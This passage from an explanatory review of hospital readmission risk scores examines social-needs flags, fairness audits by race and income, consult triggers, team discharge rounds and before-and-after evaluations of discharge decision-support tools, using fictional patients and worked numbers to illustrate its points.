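Patients with social risks return to hospital more often. Among the most medically complex patients at Kaiser, those with a social risk had 50% higher odds of a 30-day readmission during the following year. When Tucher and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, insurance, other illnesses, predicted risk of hospitalisation and earlier emergency visits, the difference shrank to 22%. Among moderately complex patients, it shrank from 33% to 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

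Much of the shrinkage probably occurs because social problems also lead to illness and emergency visits, which readmission scores already count. If Ms Cole's housing trouble had sent her to the emergency department three times, LACE would have given her 3 points for the visits, though it has no housing item. The remaining 22% may overstate the effect on readmission after a given discharge, because patients with social risks were admitted more often and so had more chances to be readmitted during the year.

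A flag with an odds ratio of 1.22 does little to help rank patients. If a quarter of patients have the flag and 10% of unflagged patients return, about 12% of flagged patients return. Ranking patients by this flag alone would give an AUC of about 0.52.

Adding social data has also helped little in direct tests. It did not help in the heart attack study that Sharda and colleagues reviewed. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Among US Adults*, a study of people with diabetes, income explained little of the difference in readmission between Black and White patients. Black patients had 15% higher odds of readmission than White patients after adjustment for age and sex, and 7% higher odds after further adjustment for illness and the hospital stay. Adding household income lowered this only to 6%. But income is a crude measure of social need because it does not show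 whether a patient has a lift home or anyone to change a dressing.

Some social information is useful enough to include in a model. Cleveland Clinic's score uses insurance and a variable that combines language, literacy and cognition. But insurance is of little use to a case manager who wants to know why a score is high. Across 126,269 discharges in 2019, the summaries shown to staff listed insurance as a reason for higher risk 125,142 times, or almost once per discharge, and health literacy 14,025 times.

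### A flag that matters without moving the AUC

In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges based on Duke, ranking patients by tier gives an AUC of 0.697. Suppose 20 of the 500 low-tier patients, like Ms Cole, have no safe place to go, and two of those 20 will return within 30 days. The hospital identifies all 20 with a social-needs question and moves them to the high tier.

| | Score alone | Score plus flag |
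|---|---|---|
| Patients in the high tier | 250 | 270 |
| Readmitted patients in the high tier | 58 | 60 |
| Patients with no safe place to go who get a case manager | 0 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.697 | 0.695 |

The hospital now helps 20 people whom it would otherwise have discharged to a car, a shelter or a dangerous home. The AUC has fallen slightly because 18 of the 20 are not readmitted but now rank above many patients who are. A researcher who tested the flag only as a predictor of readmission would recommend leaving it out.

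Even a perfect readmission model would give most of these patients a low score. Ms Cole, for example, may sleep in her car for 30 nights without needing readmission. To find out whether the flag works, a hospital has to check where flagged patients slept after discharge, whether they got their medicines, and whether they were safe.

### Audits by race, income and insurance

A score that is accurate overall can still be less accurate for some groups, but for a long time researchers seldom checked for this. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four readmission models, including LACE and HOSPITAL, and found no external validation that compared their performance in Black and White patients.

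Cleveland Clinic checked its own score and found an AUC above 0.65 in every racial and ethnic category, but calibration differed. Among patients with high scores, the model overpredicted readmission for White patients compared with Black patients. If a Black patient and a White patient both score 40, the cutoff for the red banner, the Black patient is probably at higher risk. Some Black patients just below 40 may therefore be as likely to be readmitted as White patients who get the banner.

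The AUC alone would not have revealed this, and its cause is unclear. Cleveland Clinic did not count returns to other hospitals, so part of the difference could come from White patients who returned elsewhere. The hospital also had no recorded race for 12.4% of discharges.

Adisa used data from one Boston hospital to check a readmission model in 16 patient groups defined by race or ethnicity, age, gender and insurance. AUCs ranged from 0.678 for patients on Medicaid to 0.708 for those with "other" insurance. The model missed between 37.2% and 40.5% of readmitted patients, depending on the group. It passed the study's fairness test in all 16 groups, but the test allowed gaps of 0.05 in AUC and 10 percentage points in missed readmissions.

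The gaps are small, but passing this test means only that the model misses a similar share of readmissions in each group, here nearly two in five. Adisa attributes the insurance gap to differences in patients' complexity rather than to bias, but does not test that explanation. The model also uses race as an input.

The largest of these audits, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024), covered 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. It compared LACE, a modified HOSPITAL score and a CMS model by race and neighbourhood income. In Maryland, LACE missed 72% of readmissions among White patients and 63% among Black patients. Among patients who were not readmitted, it wrongly flagged 11% of White patients and 16% of Black patients. Patients from low-income neighbourhoods likewise had a lower rate of missed readmissions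 and a higher rate of false flags than other patients.

Converting the percentages into approximate numbers of patients per 1,000 discharges gives a different impression of LACE than the percentages alone, which seem to show that it misses White patients and directs unneeded help to Black patients.

| LACE in Maryland, per 1,000 discharges | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 111 | 128 |
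| Flagged | 129 | 186 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 31 | 47 |
| Readmitted but not flagged | 80 | 81 |
| Share of flagged patients who returned | 24% | 25% |

About a quarter of the patients flagged by LACE in each group were readmitted, and the score missed nearly the same number of readmissions per 1,000 discharges in both groups. Black patients had more long-term illness and longer stays, both of which add LACE points, so more of them scored 10 or above. When more of a group reaches the cutoff, the score catches a larger share of that group's readmissions and raises more false alarms, even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

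In both states, the racial gaps in errors also varied by hospital, generally shrinking as the share of Black patients rose. But in Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were above average for Black and White patients alike, so equal error rates there did not mean that patients were doing well.

Adjusting a model to local data can reduce gaps between patient groups. When Wang and colleagues retrained the CMS model on Maryland patients, its AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and the difference between Black and White patients in missed readmissions fell from 10 percentage points to 5. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports that a similar approach improved a hospital model that predicts malnutrition. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual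 outcome, fell from 0.30 to 0.23 for Black patients and from 0.24 to 0.19 for White patients.

None of the three readmission audits compares patients by language. Cleveland Clinic's combined variable would make this difficult, because it puts a patient who speaks only Vietnamese in the same category as an English speaker with dementia. The first patient might need only an interpreter and translated instructions, while the second may need someone at home all day.

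### When use of care stands in for need

Retraining fits a model to recorded outcomes, so it helps only if the records show who needed care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. This bias cut the number of Black patients chosen for extra care by more than half.

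The score could predict cost accurately and still measure need poorly, so an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have missed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses.

Readmission, like cost, records the care a patient received. Someone who becomes seriously ill at home may not be readmitted because they have no transport, fear the bill, or die before help arrives. Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, and 20 in each group need to return to hospital within 30 days.

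| | Easy access to hospital | Poor access to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to return | 20 | 20 |
| Returned | 18 | 12 |
| Needed to return but recorded as a success | 2 | 8 |

A model that gives every patient a risk of 20% correctly predicts need in both groups. But compared with the records, it seems to overpredict by 2 percentage points for the first group and by 8 for the second, whose patients have poor access. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it will give the second group a predicted risk of 12%. If the cutoff for follow-up calls is 15%, the hospital would then stop offering them to the patients who find it hardest to come back.

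Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the false alarms among Black and low-income patients. These patients had more long-term illness, and some may have put off care or been readmitted in another state, which the data would not show. Wang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that White and wealthier patients use more care than they need, which would add readmissions that a score based on illness cannot predict. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither. The LACE figures do not show whether either is correct, because longer stays and more illness would produce the same pattern of errors even if every patient who needed to return had done so.

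Kaiser's results give indirect evidence that outcomes go missing more often for patients with a social risk. Among the most complex patients, 8.1% of those with a social risk left Kaiser's insurance within the year and 9.6% died, compared with 6.1% and 8.2% of those without one. Someone who dies at home or changes insurer may never appear as a readmission. LACE avoids part of this problem by predicting death as well as readmission. To find the other missing outcomes, a hospital would have to contact patients who did not return and ask how they were.

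### Flags without services

One objection to social-needs screening is that it creates work without helping anyone if the hospital has nothing to offer. At the Wisconsin hospital where Holland tested the ESDP, questioning all 10,500 adults admitted in a year for three minutes each would take 525 hours, about a quarter of one full-time job. If 23% of them had a need, as at Kaiser, staff would have about 2,400 patients to follow up, or six or seven a day. Spending an hour on each would take more than one full-time job. The hospital's share might be lower, since Kaiser studied only medically complex patients, but finding someone housing takes far longer than an hour.

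Flags may also stigmatise patients. A doctor who sees the word "homeless" in Ms Cole's record might take her pain less seriously or assume that she will not finish her antibiotics. She might also refuse to answer if she feared that her partner could see the record. Misra-Hebert and colleagues could not determine whether showing staff the reasons for a high score, which sometimes included a history of drug abuse, changed what they did. Their study therefore gives no evidence that such labels help or harm patients.

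The objection is weaker when a patient's answer can change the discharge itself. If the doctor knows that Ms Cole sleeps in her car, the hospital can send her out with an antibiotic that needs no fridge and book a clinic visit instead of relying on a phone she may not be able to charge. Staff can also keep her until the morning, when a social worker can call a women's refuge. The hospital can do all of this without a housing programme, provided someone reads the flag before she leaves.

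Another reply is that managers need a count of unmet needs to justify hiring a second social worker. This argument is weaker because today's patients answer personal questions to help later patients, who benefit only if managers act on the count. Hospitals with few services could start with what they need to know before discharge: where the patient will sleep that night, how they will get there, and who will be with them. They could also ask whether the patient wants help and limit who can see the answers.

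## Studies of consult triggers and team review

Mr Dunn, a fourth fictional patient, is 76 and has poor eyesight. He comes in through the emergency department with a urinary infection and is well enough to leave after two days. His wife used to sort his pills, cook and drive him to appointments, but she had a stroke last week and is now in a nursing facility. He has no recent emergency visits and no illness that counts towards the Charlson score, so his LACE score is 5, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%.

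Suppose the hospital adds a LACE item for the loss of a caregiver, which is what makes it unsafe to send Mr Dunn home. Each LACE point raises the odds by 21%. If the loss raised his odds by 22%, as social risks did among Kaiser's most complex patients, the item would be worth about one point. His total would go from 5 to 6, well short of the usual cutoff of 10.

With a consult trigger, a single finding is enough to prompt a consult. If the rule is to call the social worker whenever a patient has no caregiver at home, she sees Mr Dunn whatever his other results. But the rule also sends her to patients who may not need her, such as one whose sister has already moved in to help. It also works only if someone has recorded the finding, and Mr Dunn's record may still list him as living with his wife.

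### Trigger lists in Hong Kong and Maine

The Hong Kong framework combines a score with separate flags. Patients aged 60 or over who score above 0.2 on HARRPE, a local readmission tool, count as high-risk and need a complex discharge arrangement. Staff also assess every patient on seven other points, any of which can trigger discharge planning:

- who lives with the patient, including whether the patient is alone only by day or only at night
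- whether anyone provides care, and who
- any loss of ability in daily activities since before the illness
- how well the patient walks
- falls in the past year
- mental state
- whether the patient takes medicines as prescribed

Mr Dunn could get a tailored plan based on the second point alone. Having company at home and having someone there who can provide care are separate items, which helps when a patient lives with a spouse who cannot look after anyone.

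The panel had more doubts about the score than about most of the flags. In the first round, only 67% of members rated HARRPE highly for validity, and the panel then reworded the statement to say that the tool could identify "a proportion" of older people at higher risk. Six of the seven flags passed in that round. But Yam and colleagues leave staff to act on the flags "as appropriate", without saying which answers should trigger a consult, so two nurses could make different decisions about Mr Dunn. The panel also judged statements on paper, so its agreement is not evidence that the flags identify the right patients.

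BOOST (Better Outcomes for Older Adults Through Safe Transitions), an American discharge programme, uses a checklist of eight risk factors whose names all begin with P. The form in the American College of Cardiology's *The 8Ps* lists actions for each factor, and a named person signs for them. Northern Light Health, a hospital group in Maine, displays the same eight headings in its record system, but its *Readmission Prevention for Acute Care Managers* (2025) defines several of them differently.

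| Heading | American College of Cardiology | Northern Light Health |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | More than 10 routine medicines, or a high-risk one | 15 or more routine medicines, or a high-risk one |
| Patient support | Isolation, nobody to help with care, or little contact with primary care | Homelessness, or a fall in the past three months |
| Earlier hospital use | An unplanned admission in the past six months | Three emergency visits or an observation stay in the past six months |
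| Palliative care | Death within a year would not be a surprise, or the patient has a serious progressive illness | The patient already has a palliative care consult |

Mr Dunn meets the cardiologists' definition of poor support but not Northern Light's. Mr Boyd's fourteen medicines would count on the cardiologists' form, but at Northern Light they would count only if at least one were high-risk. MDedge described an earlier seven-item version of the list that set the limit at five medicines and had an item for having no caregiver.

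Northern Light probably chose definitions that its record system could fill in from existing data. This saves staff time, but it means that the palliative care heading, for example, cannot prompt a consult, because it appears only after someone has requested one. A hospital can therefore report that it uses BOOST without having a trigger for patients who have lost a caregiver.

Care managers at Northern Light see the eight headings beside a readmission score from 20 to 80, where 60 or more is high. The same pages list consults with social work, pharmacy, physical therapy and occupational therapy. Only care management staff record barriers to discharge there, so a ward nurse who hears about Mrs Dunn's stroke has to tell a care manager or write it somewhere else. BOOST has a second checklist, on how prepared the patient is to leave. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Project BOOST Increases Patient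 Understanding*, it covers practical and psychological worries, which would give Mr Dunn a chance to mention his wife.

### Who starts a consult, and what happens when too many fire

A hospital can call in a pharmacist for patients with a long medicine list, a physiotherapist for those who have recently lost walking ability, and a social worker for those without a caregiver. Each rule may be sensible by itself, but the workload adds up. If eight such rules each apply to 10% of patients, independently of one another, 57% of patients will trigger at least one consult (1 − 0.9⁸). Real findings overlap, which lowers the figure, but Holland objected that nearly every inpatient has at least one item on such lists.

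The workload also depends on who starts the consult. A nurse or doctor can request it, the record system can alert someone who then decides, or the system can place an order that the doctor can cancel. Kate Courtright and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested automatic orders for palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and stress in serious illness. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* (2024) describes the trial, in which 11 hospitals switched to automatic orders in a random sequence. The patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, dementia or kidney failure.

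Automatic orders raised the share of patients who saw a palliative care specialist from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations happened 1.2 days earlier. Clinicians cancelled 9.6% of the orders. In 53.1% of cancellations, the reason was that the patient had no palliative care needs at the time (Healio, 2024).

Of every 1,000 automatic orders, clinicians cancelled about 96, and 439 led to a consultation. Roughly 465 were not cancelled, but the patient still did not see a specialist. The hospitals did not have to hire more palliative care staff, so a shortage of specialists may explain much of this gap, and some patients may have gone home before they could be seen. The trigger solved the problem of doctors not requesting consultations, but an open order could mislead a ward team into thinking a specialist was coming.

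The low cancellation rate is weak evidence that the trigger identified the right patients. Orders stay in place unless a doctor removes them, so some may have remained because the doctor had no opinion. Courtright interpreted the rate more modestly, as a sign that clinicians found the orders acceptable.

Length of stay did not change overall. In a secondary analysis, the median stay was 9.6% shorter for patients who saw a specialist only because of the automatic order. More patients went to hospice, and mortality did not change. An earlier before-and-after study of 81 patients with dementia, cited in *Primary palliative care recommendations for critical care clinicians*, found shorter stays with triggered consults. The larger trial makes it doubtful that a trigger will shorten stays across a whole hospital if specialists reach fewer than half of the patients.

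A prediction can also trigger a consult, as in a Mayo Clinic palliative care trial. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested this approach with 562 outpatients identified by an algorithm. Doctors could opt out of the automatic consult order but had to give a reason. The consultation rate was 44% with the automatic order and 8% under usual care.

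### A team round, step by step

Staff at a team meeting can raise anything they have noticed, including findings that no trigger rule covers. In *Impact of Discharge Rounds on Patient Flow and Hospital Outcomes*, Bechir and Anja (2025) reviewed 38 studies of these meetings and concluded that the essential team is a doctor, a case manager and a nurse. Others join when patients need them. The last column below applies the review's account of each role to Mr Dunn.

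| Person | Usual contribution | What they might add about Mr Dunn |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Medical readiness and treatment decisions | The infection is clearing and he can leave tomorrow |
| Nurse | Overnight events and current condition | He asked her to read his pill packet to him |
| Case manager | Services after discharge and insurance | A home nurse could start on Friday |
| Pharmacist | Complicated prescriptions and approvals | His pills can come sorted by day |
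| Social worker | Housing, support and community services | His wife cannot come home this month |
| Therapist | Mobility, sometimes in a written report | He walks well but misses the bottom stair |

Before the team meets at Corewell Health, a hospital group in Michigan, a nurse care manager spends about 30 seconds on each patient's transition score and confirms or changes it. The rest of the team can't see the score until then. Corewell Health's *Reducing Readmission Risk Through Whole-Person Design* (2024), an entry for an industry award, explains that doctors had distrusted a fully automated score. The team then sees the score as green, yellow or red and can hover over it to see what contributed to it.

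Bechir and Anja favour holding team review meetings before 9 a.m., while there is still time to arrange medicines and transport that day. They found that meetings shorter than 15 minutes left too little time to solve problems and that those longer than 30 tended to lose focus. Some hospitals allow two minutes per patient, in which the team has to agree on what is delaying the discharge, who will deal with it and by when.

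**When people disagree.** Suppose the doctor wants Mr Dunn to go home tomorrow, but the nurse thinks he cannot manage his pills. The doctor has the final say on treatment and writes the discharge order, but the case manager can still move Mr Dunn to a higher planning tier. They could settle the question by having the nurse watch him sort his pills that afternoon. Disagreements are harder to settle when the doctor is not at the team meeting. *Process Improvement Initiative to Reduce Average Length of Stay* describes a community hospital that stopped requiring doctors to attend so that they could concentrate on discharges before noon. If the doctor is absent, the nurse has to raise any objection after the meeting.

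Reviewers can check an override later only if the record includes the original score, the new tier, the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. If the system keeps only the nurse's corrected tier, a later validation study will wrongly attribute the nurse's judgement to the model.

### Trials of structured rounds

Early trials gave good reason to expect structured rounds to help. *Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions to clarify roles* summarises a 2010 randomised trial at a teaching hospital, where a nurse manager and a medical director jointly led daily meetings averaging 33.5 minutes. Nurses on the unit with the meetings rated teamwork more highly, but junior doctors' ratings of communication did not differ. O'Leary, Creden and colleagues, in *Implementation of Unit-Based Interventions to Improve Teamwork and Patient Safety*, report that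 structured rounds also reduced adverse events in an earlier study of two units.

In a larger test, reported in *Effect of Complementary Interventions to Redesign Care on Teamwork and Quality* (O'Leary, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), four American hospitals each chose one medical unit to reorganise and another as a control. The reorganised units had structured rounds, doctors based on the unit, joint leadership by a nurse and a doctor, performance reports and activities to involve patients. Nurses' median teamwork score rose from 80 to 88 out of 100, but there was no difference in length of stay, readmissions or patient experience among the 3,773 patients.

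The share of patients with an adverse event rose by 0.43 percentage points on the reorganised units and by 1.61 on the control units. After adjustment, the difference was 0.92 points in favour of the reorganised units, with a confidence interval from 2.49 points better to 0.64 points worse. *A multifaceted intervention to redesign systems to improve teamwork and quality*, an earlier conference report, associated the programme with fewer adverse events but cautioned that the result came from an unexpected rise on the control units. The final paper does not report this association. Adverse events were rarer than the researchers expected, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

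The best evidence of shorter stays comes from Switzerland. Kutz, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Interprofessional Discharge Planning Using an Electronic Health Record Tool*, compared seven hospitals that adopted a planning tool with 75 that did not, across 493,486 hospital stays. All the patients had at least two diagnoses. The tool gave each profession a task:

1. In the emergency department, staff estimated a discharge date and listed anything likely to delay it.
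2. On the ward, doctors revised the date daily, nurses completed a post-acute care score on the first day, and social workers contacted facilities early if the patient needed one.
3. Before discharge, doctors and nurses went through medicines, appointments and warning signs with the patient.

Stays became 0.9 hours shorter with each month of use, or 10.5 hours shorter after a year. Readmissions, deaths in hospital and discharges to facilities did not increase. The comparison group was large enough that a national trend is an unlikely explanation, but the seven hospitals had volunteered, and most had worked with the researchers before. It is also unclear which part of the tool contributed to the shorter stays.

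The unchanged readmission rate is less reassuring than it looks, because Swiss billing rules counted a patient who returned to the same hospital within 18 days for a related problem as still being in the original stay. If using the tool had led to some patients going home too early, those returns would have appeared as longer stays instead of readmissions. Average stays still fell, so such returns cannot have cancelled out the time saved.

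Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. Bechir and Anja conclude that well-designed rounds can shorten stays. However, only five of the 38 studies they reviewed were randomised trials, and they did not formally assess the risk of bias. They often attributed a programme's failure to poor structure or loss of focus, which is easy to do once the result is known. *Optimizing ward rounds*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, found that checklists improved documentation and shortened intensive-care stays without making the rounds longer. It covers ward rounds of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about discharge meetings.

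A shorter stay would not show that the team had noticed Mr Dunn had no caregiver, since he might have gone home a day sooner without one. Kutz and colleagues phoned patients 30 days after admission to ask about daily activities and satisfaction, which are more relevant measures, but they did not report the answers in this article.

### A model that predicts the discharge date

Teams often plan around an expected discharge date, but doctors' estimates of it are often wrong. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (Mahyoub, Dougherty and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Virtua Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, built for its team rounds. Once a patient has been in hospital for 18 hours, the model predicts the date from age, sex, marital status, admission details, complaints and medical problems. The team sees this prediction in a column beside the clinicians' own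 estimate.

The model does not predict when the particular patient will leave. Its target is Medicare's benchmark for the patient's diagnosis group, the geometric mean length of stay:

benchmark = (stay₁ × stay₂ × … × stayₙ)^(1/n)

For stays of 2, 3, 4 and 18 days, the ordinary average is 6.75 days and the geometric mean is about 4.6, because one very long stay has less influence. The model assigns each patient to one of five groups, from one day to five or more. Mahyoub and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

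F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

In testing, the model's F1 score was 53%, compared with 18% for the old practice of assuming three days for everyone. The model's score fell to 44% in daily use across 52,885 stays. The researchers suggest that the live data differed from the training data and that staff may have changed how they worked.

On average, the model's estimates were 0.12 days below the benchmark, and clinicians' first estimates were 1.22 days below it. Patients actually stayed 0.56 days longer than the benchmark, so the model's forecasts were too short by about 0.7 days on average and the clinicians' by about 1.8. These averages do not show how often the model was closer for an individual patient.

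Days spent in hospital beyond the benchmark fell by 19% between 2022 and 2023, the model's first year in use. Mahyoub and colleagues credit the model with a significant role in the drop, but Virtua introduced other technology at the same time, and the study had no comparison hospitals. The researchers also describe the 75% of predictions at or below the benchmark as prompting early planning, but they did not measure whether anyone changed a date, called a facility sooner or altered a plan after seeing a prediction.

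The model could mislead Mr Dunn's team because its only information about his home is that he is married, and it never updates its first estimate. The estimated date might still help him if someone at the meeting asks what would stop him from leaving by then.

### Whether the team catches what the score misses

Corewell comes closest to counting human corrections. Nurses there changed about 10% of scores at first and 5% to 7% later. These figures combine raised and lowered scores, and Corewell did not check the changes against what patients turned out to need.

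A rough calculation indicates how much such changes could achieve. Corewell's readmission model flagged 18% of inpatients. Of those flagged, 23% were readmitted, and they made up 30% of all readmissions. Among 1,000 patients, that is about 41 readmissions in the flagged group and 97 outside it. If nurses changed 7% of scores, each time raising an unflagged patient to high risk, and those 70 patients returned as often as the flagged ones, the nurses would catch about 16 of the 97. They could catch more by choosing patients very well, but some of the real changes presumably lowered scores. Nurses may also have raised scores for people like Mr Dunn, who need help but may never be readmitted.

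Corewell also reports that the AUC rose from 0.63–0.74 to 0.80–0.85. This rise cannot be attributed to the nurses' checks, because the new score also included whether the patient had a regular doctor, and the later figures are for combined hospital use.

Some of the studies in Bechir and Anja's review offer more direct evidence that one team member notices what others miss. Hospitals that left nurses out of the meetings often brought them back after finding that patients declared ready to leave had uncontrolled pain or confusion. In these cases, though, the nurses were correcting their colleagues rather than a score.

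A team can also correct scores only for the patients it discusses. The general medicine unit in *The Impact of Patient-Centered, Structured Interdisciplinary Bedside Rounds on Medical Staff Satisfaction* has 44 beds. Discussing 44 patients for two minutes each would take 88 minutes, so a 30-minute meeting would cover only 15. If the team starts with the highest readmission scores, it will not reach Mr Dunn.

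Sorting the list this way also makes the score look better than it is. Suppose six of the 15 patients discussed have an unmet need, and so do five of the other 29. The team finds five of the first six and none of the other five. An audit of the meeting notes would show that every need the team found was in a high scorer, and managers might conclude that the team could safely skip low scorers.

The team could instead start with the 29 low scorers and ask the nurse whether anything has changed at home for each patient. At 20 seconds per patient, this would take just under ten minutes and leave time to discuss ten of the high scorers. The other five would have to wait, and some may need discussion more than most of the 29. But the nurse would have a chance to mention having read Mr Dunn his pill packet.

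## Before-and-after studies of hospitals that acted on a score

Even a score that ranks patients well may not improve their outcomes, so some hospitals have compared outcomes before and after staff began acting on one. Such studies are scarce. Fakha and Boonstra (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, searched for studies of AI tools that help move patients between care settings and found only 21 eligible studies from 2013 to 2025.

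### How a readmission rate can fall without the score

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a year, and about 140 of them usually return within 30 days. One year 160 return, so the managers buy a risk score. Staff use it to choose 250 patients, who each get a pharmacist's review and two follow-up calls. The next year 120 patients return. In this invented example the score prevented three readmissions, but the managers might credit it with preventing 40.

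| Reason for the fall | Fewer readmissions |
|---|---|
| The bad year was partly bad luck | 20 |
| Readmissions fell at every hospital in the region | 10 |
| The reviews and calls would have helped even if nurses had chosen the 250 patients | 7 |
| The score chose patients who gained more from the help | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

The first reason is regression to the mean. An unusually high rate tends to move back towards the average, so a hospital that acts after a bad year will probably improve whatever it does. The second is a secular trend, a change over time that would have happened without the programme. A comparison hospital can reveal this trend if both hospitals share it.

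The last two reasons are hard to separate because the hospital introduced the score, the reviews and the calls at the same time, as a bundled intervention. Even a perfect comparison hospital would show only that the three together prevented ten readmissions.

### Telling case managers whom to refer

The Discharge Decision Support System (D2S2) uses information that nurses collect at admission to identify patients who need post-acute care. Kathryn Bowles, a nursing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led its development. Bowles, Hanlon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Discharge Planning Decision Support on Time to Readmission*, tested a paper version on four medical units of one hospital. In the first phase, staff completed the tool for 281 patients but did not show case managers the results. In the second phase, with 252 patients, case managers saw the results, along with advice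 to refer high-risk patients to post-acute care and not to refer low-risk ones.

Readmissions among high-risk patients were 6 percentage points lower in the second phase at 30 days and 9 points lower at 60 days. The researchers describe each fall as a 26% relative reduction, which implies first-phase readmission rates of about 23% at 30 days (6 ÷ 0.26) and 35% at 60 days (9 ÷ 0.26). Both rates are plausible, and in a later D2S2 study the 30-day rate was 22.2% before the tool was introduced.

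The percentages are therefore consistent, but the sample was small. Even if all 533 patients had been high-risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13 points better to 1 point worse at 30 days, and from about 1 to 17 points better at 60 days. Some patients were low-risk, so the real intervals must be wider.

The two phases also took place at different times. *What is the evidence for the management of patients along the pathway*, an evidence review, warns that other interventions may have caused the change. A new discharge nurse or an extra follow-up clinic would have changed the figures in the same way as the tool.

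Bowles's team then turned D2S2 into software and installed it on six units in three hospitals, with 76 other units for comparison. The 30-day readmission rate among high-risk patients fell from 22.2% to 9.4%, about twice the drop in percentage points seen with the paper version. Similar advice seems unlikely to work so much better on a screen, so something else may have contributed. HealthExec names Eric Heil, who co-wrote *Successful Electronic Implementation of Discharge Referral Decision Support* (Bowles, Chittams and colleagues, 2015), as co-founder and chief executive of RightCare, the company behind the software. This commercial link makes an independent test more desirable, though it does not make the result wrong.

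Bowles's later tool, the Discharge Referral Expert System for Care Transitions (DIRECT), advises staff whether to refer a patient and, if so, whether to home care or a facility. Bowles, Ratcliffe and colleagues built it from the judgements of 171 experts on case studies drawn from patient records (*Nurse Generated EHR Data Supports Post-Acute Care Referral Decision Making*, 2018). DIRECT should be less likely than the ESDP to copy local habits, because it draws on a wide panel rather than one hospital group's past referrals.

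Two hospitals tested DIRECT, a decision support tool, on patients aged 55 and over. According to Medical Xpress' *New decision support tool improves discharge outcomes* (2018), clinicians did not see its advice for the 3,302 patients in the four-month control phase. For the 5,006 patients in the six-month intervention phase, they received it within 24 hours of admission, with updates twice a day.

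DIRECT recommended post-acute care for about a quarter more patients than clinicians referred. Seeing its advice did not significantly change the share of patients clinicians referred, so they must have overridden many of its recommendations. However, the kinds of patients they referred did change, and inpatient readmissions fell significantly at every interval from the same day to 30 days.

Return visits to the emergency department did not fall. Patients may have been less ill when they came back, or emergency doctors may have become less willing to admit them. The phases also covered different months, so seasonal illness could have affected the comparison. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the two patient groups, but this would not remove the effect of a change in how the hospitals decided whom to admit.

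Readmissions fell most among patients whom both the clinician and the DIRECT algorithm would refer, but the makeup of this group probably changed between the phases. In the control phase, clinicians agreed with DIRECT without knowing its advice. In the intervention phase, the group also included patients whom clinicians referred only because the advice had persuaded them. The larger fall in this group therefore may not mean that clinicians should have followed the advice more often.

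### Letting low scorers go without a case manager

D2S2 and DIRECT help staff find patients who need more care, but Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital in Boston used the ESDP mainly to find patients who could do without a full assessment. The 171-bed hospital could not add to its seven case managers, who each covered 18 patients. Nursing homes had lost staff and beds during the pandemic, so difficult discharges took longer to arrange.

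Grafton, Bowen Brady and colleagues describe the project in *Implementation of a Modified Early Screening for Discharge Tool* (2023). They replaced the ESDP's disability scale, which the hospital's record system did not include, with the nurses' rating of how much help a patient needed to move. From September to November 2021, case managers on one 36-bed unit fully assessed new patients who scored 10 or more. If a patient scored lower, a case manager read the chart, recorded that no further help seemed necessary, and listened for problems at the daily team meeting. A second 36-bed unit continued its usual practice.

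The project included 718 patients, 376 on the unit with the screen and 342 on the other. Adjusted for the complexity of patients' conditions, the average stay was 3.91 days with the screen and 4.46 days without it. The difference of 0.55 days could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

Monthly figures give another reason for caution. Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital's *Implementation of a Modified Early Screening for Discharge Planning Tool*, a poster about the project, lists adjusted stays from June to December. Averaging the three months before the project and the three months during it gives these results:

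| Unit | June to August | September to November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the screen | 3.96 days | 3.86 days | −0.10 |
| Usual practice | 4.13 days | 4.54 days | +0.40 |

Most of the gap therefore opened because stays grew longer on the comparison unit. The screen may have prevented a similar rise on the unit that used it. But with one unit in each group, a few patients who waited weeks for a nursing-home bed could have produced the same pattern.

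It is also unclear how similar the two groups were. Grafton and colleagues report no significant differences in age, sex, race, ethnicity or language. However, the column headings in their table list 342 and 376 patients, while the counts by sex add up to 722 and 949. The table may count hospital stays instead of patients, or cover a larger group than the one in the project.

The screen gave 201 patients (53.5%) a low score, and case managers said this freed the same share of their workload for complex patients. This is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that planning for low scorers would have taken as long as planning for high scorers, and because case managers still had to read the low scorers' charts.

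Two case managers who did not work on the unit audited 370 charts, calculated each patient's original ESDP score and compared it with the modified one. The two scores fell on different sides of the cutoff for 50 patients. Of these, 35 met the cutoff only on the modified score and got a full assessment. The other 15 would have qualified on the original score but did not get an assessment at admission.

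Case managers later assessed ten of those 15 after reading the chart or hearing about them at a team meeting. Some had circumstances that neither version covers, such as travel outside the United States. The auditors judged that the other five had the right score at admission. Three of these five became sicker during their stay, which the team noticed at its meetings. One was waiting for a psychiatric placement, and one got a case manager through a surgical recovery programme.

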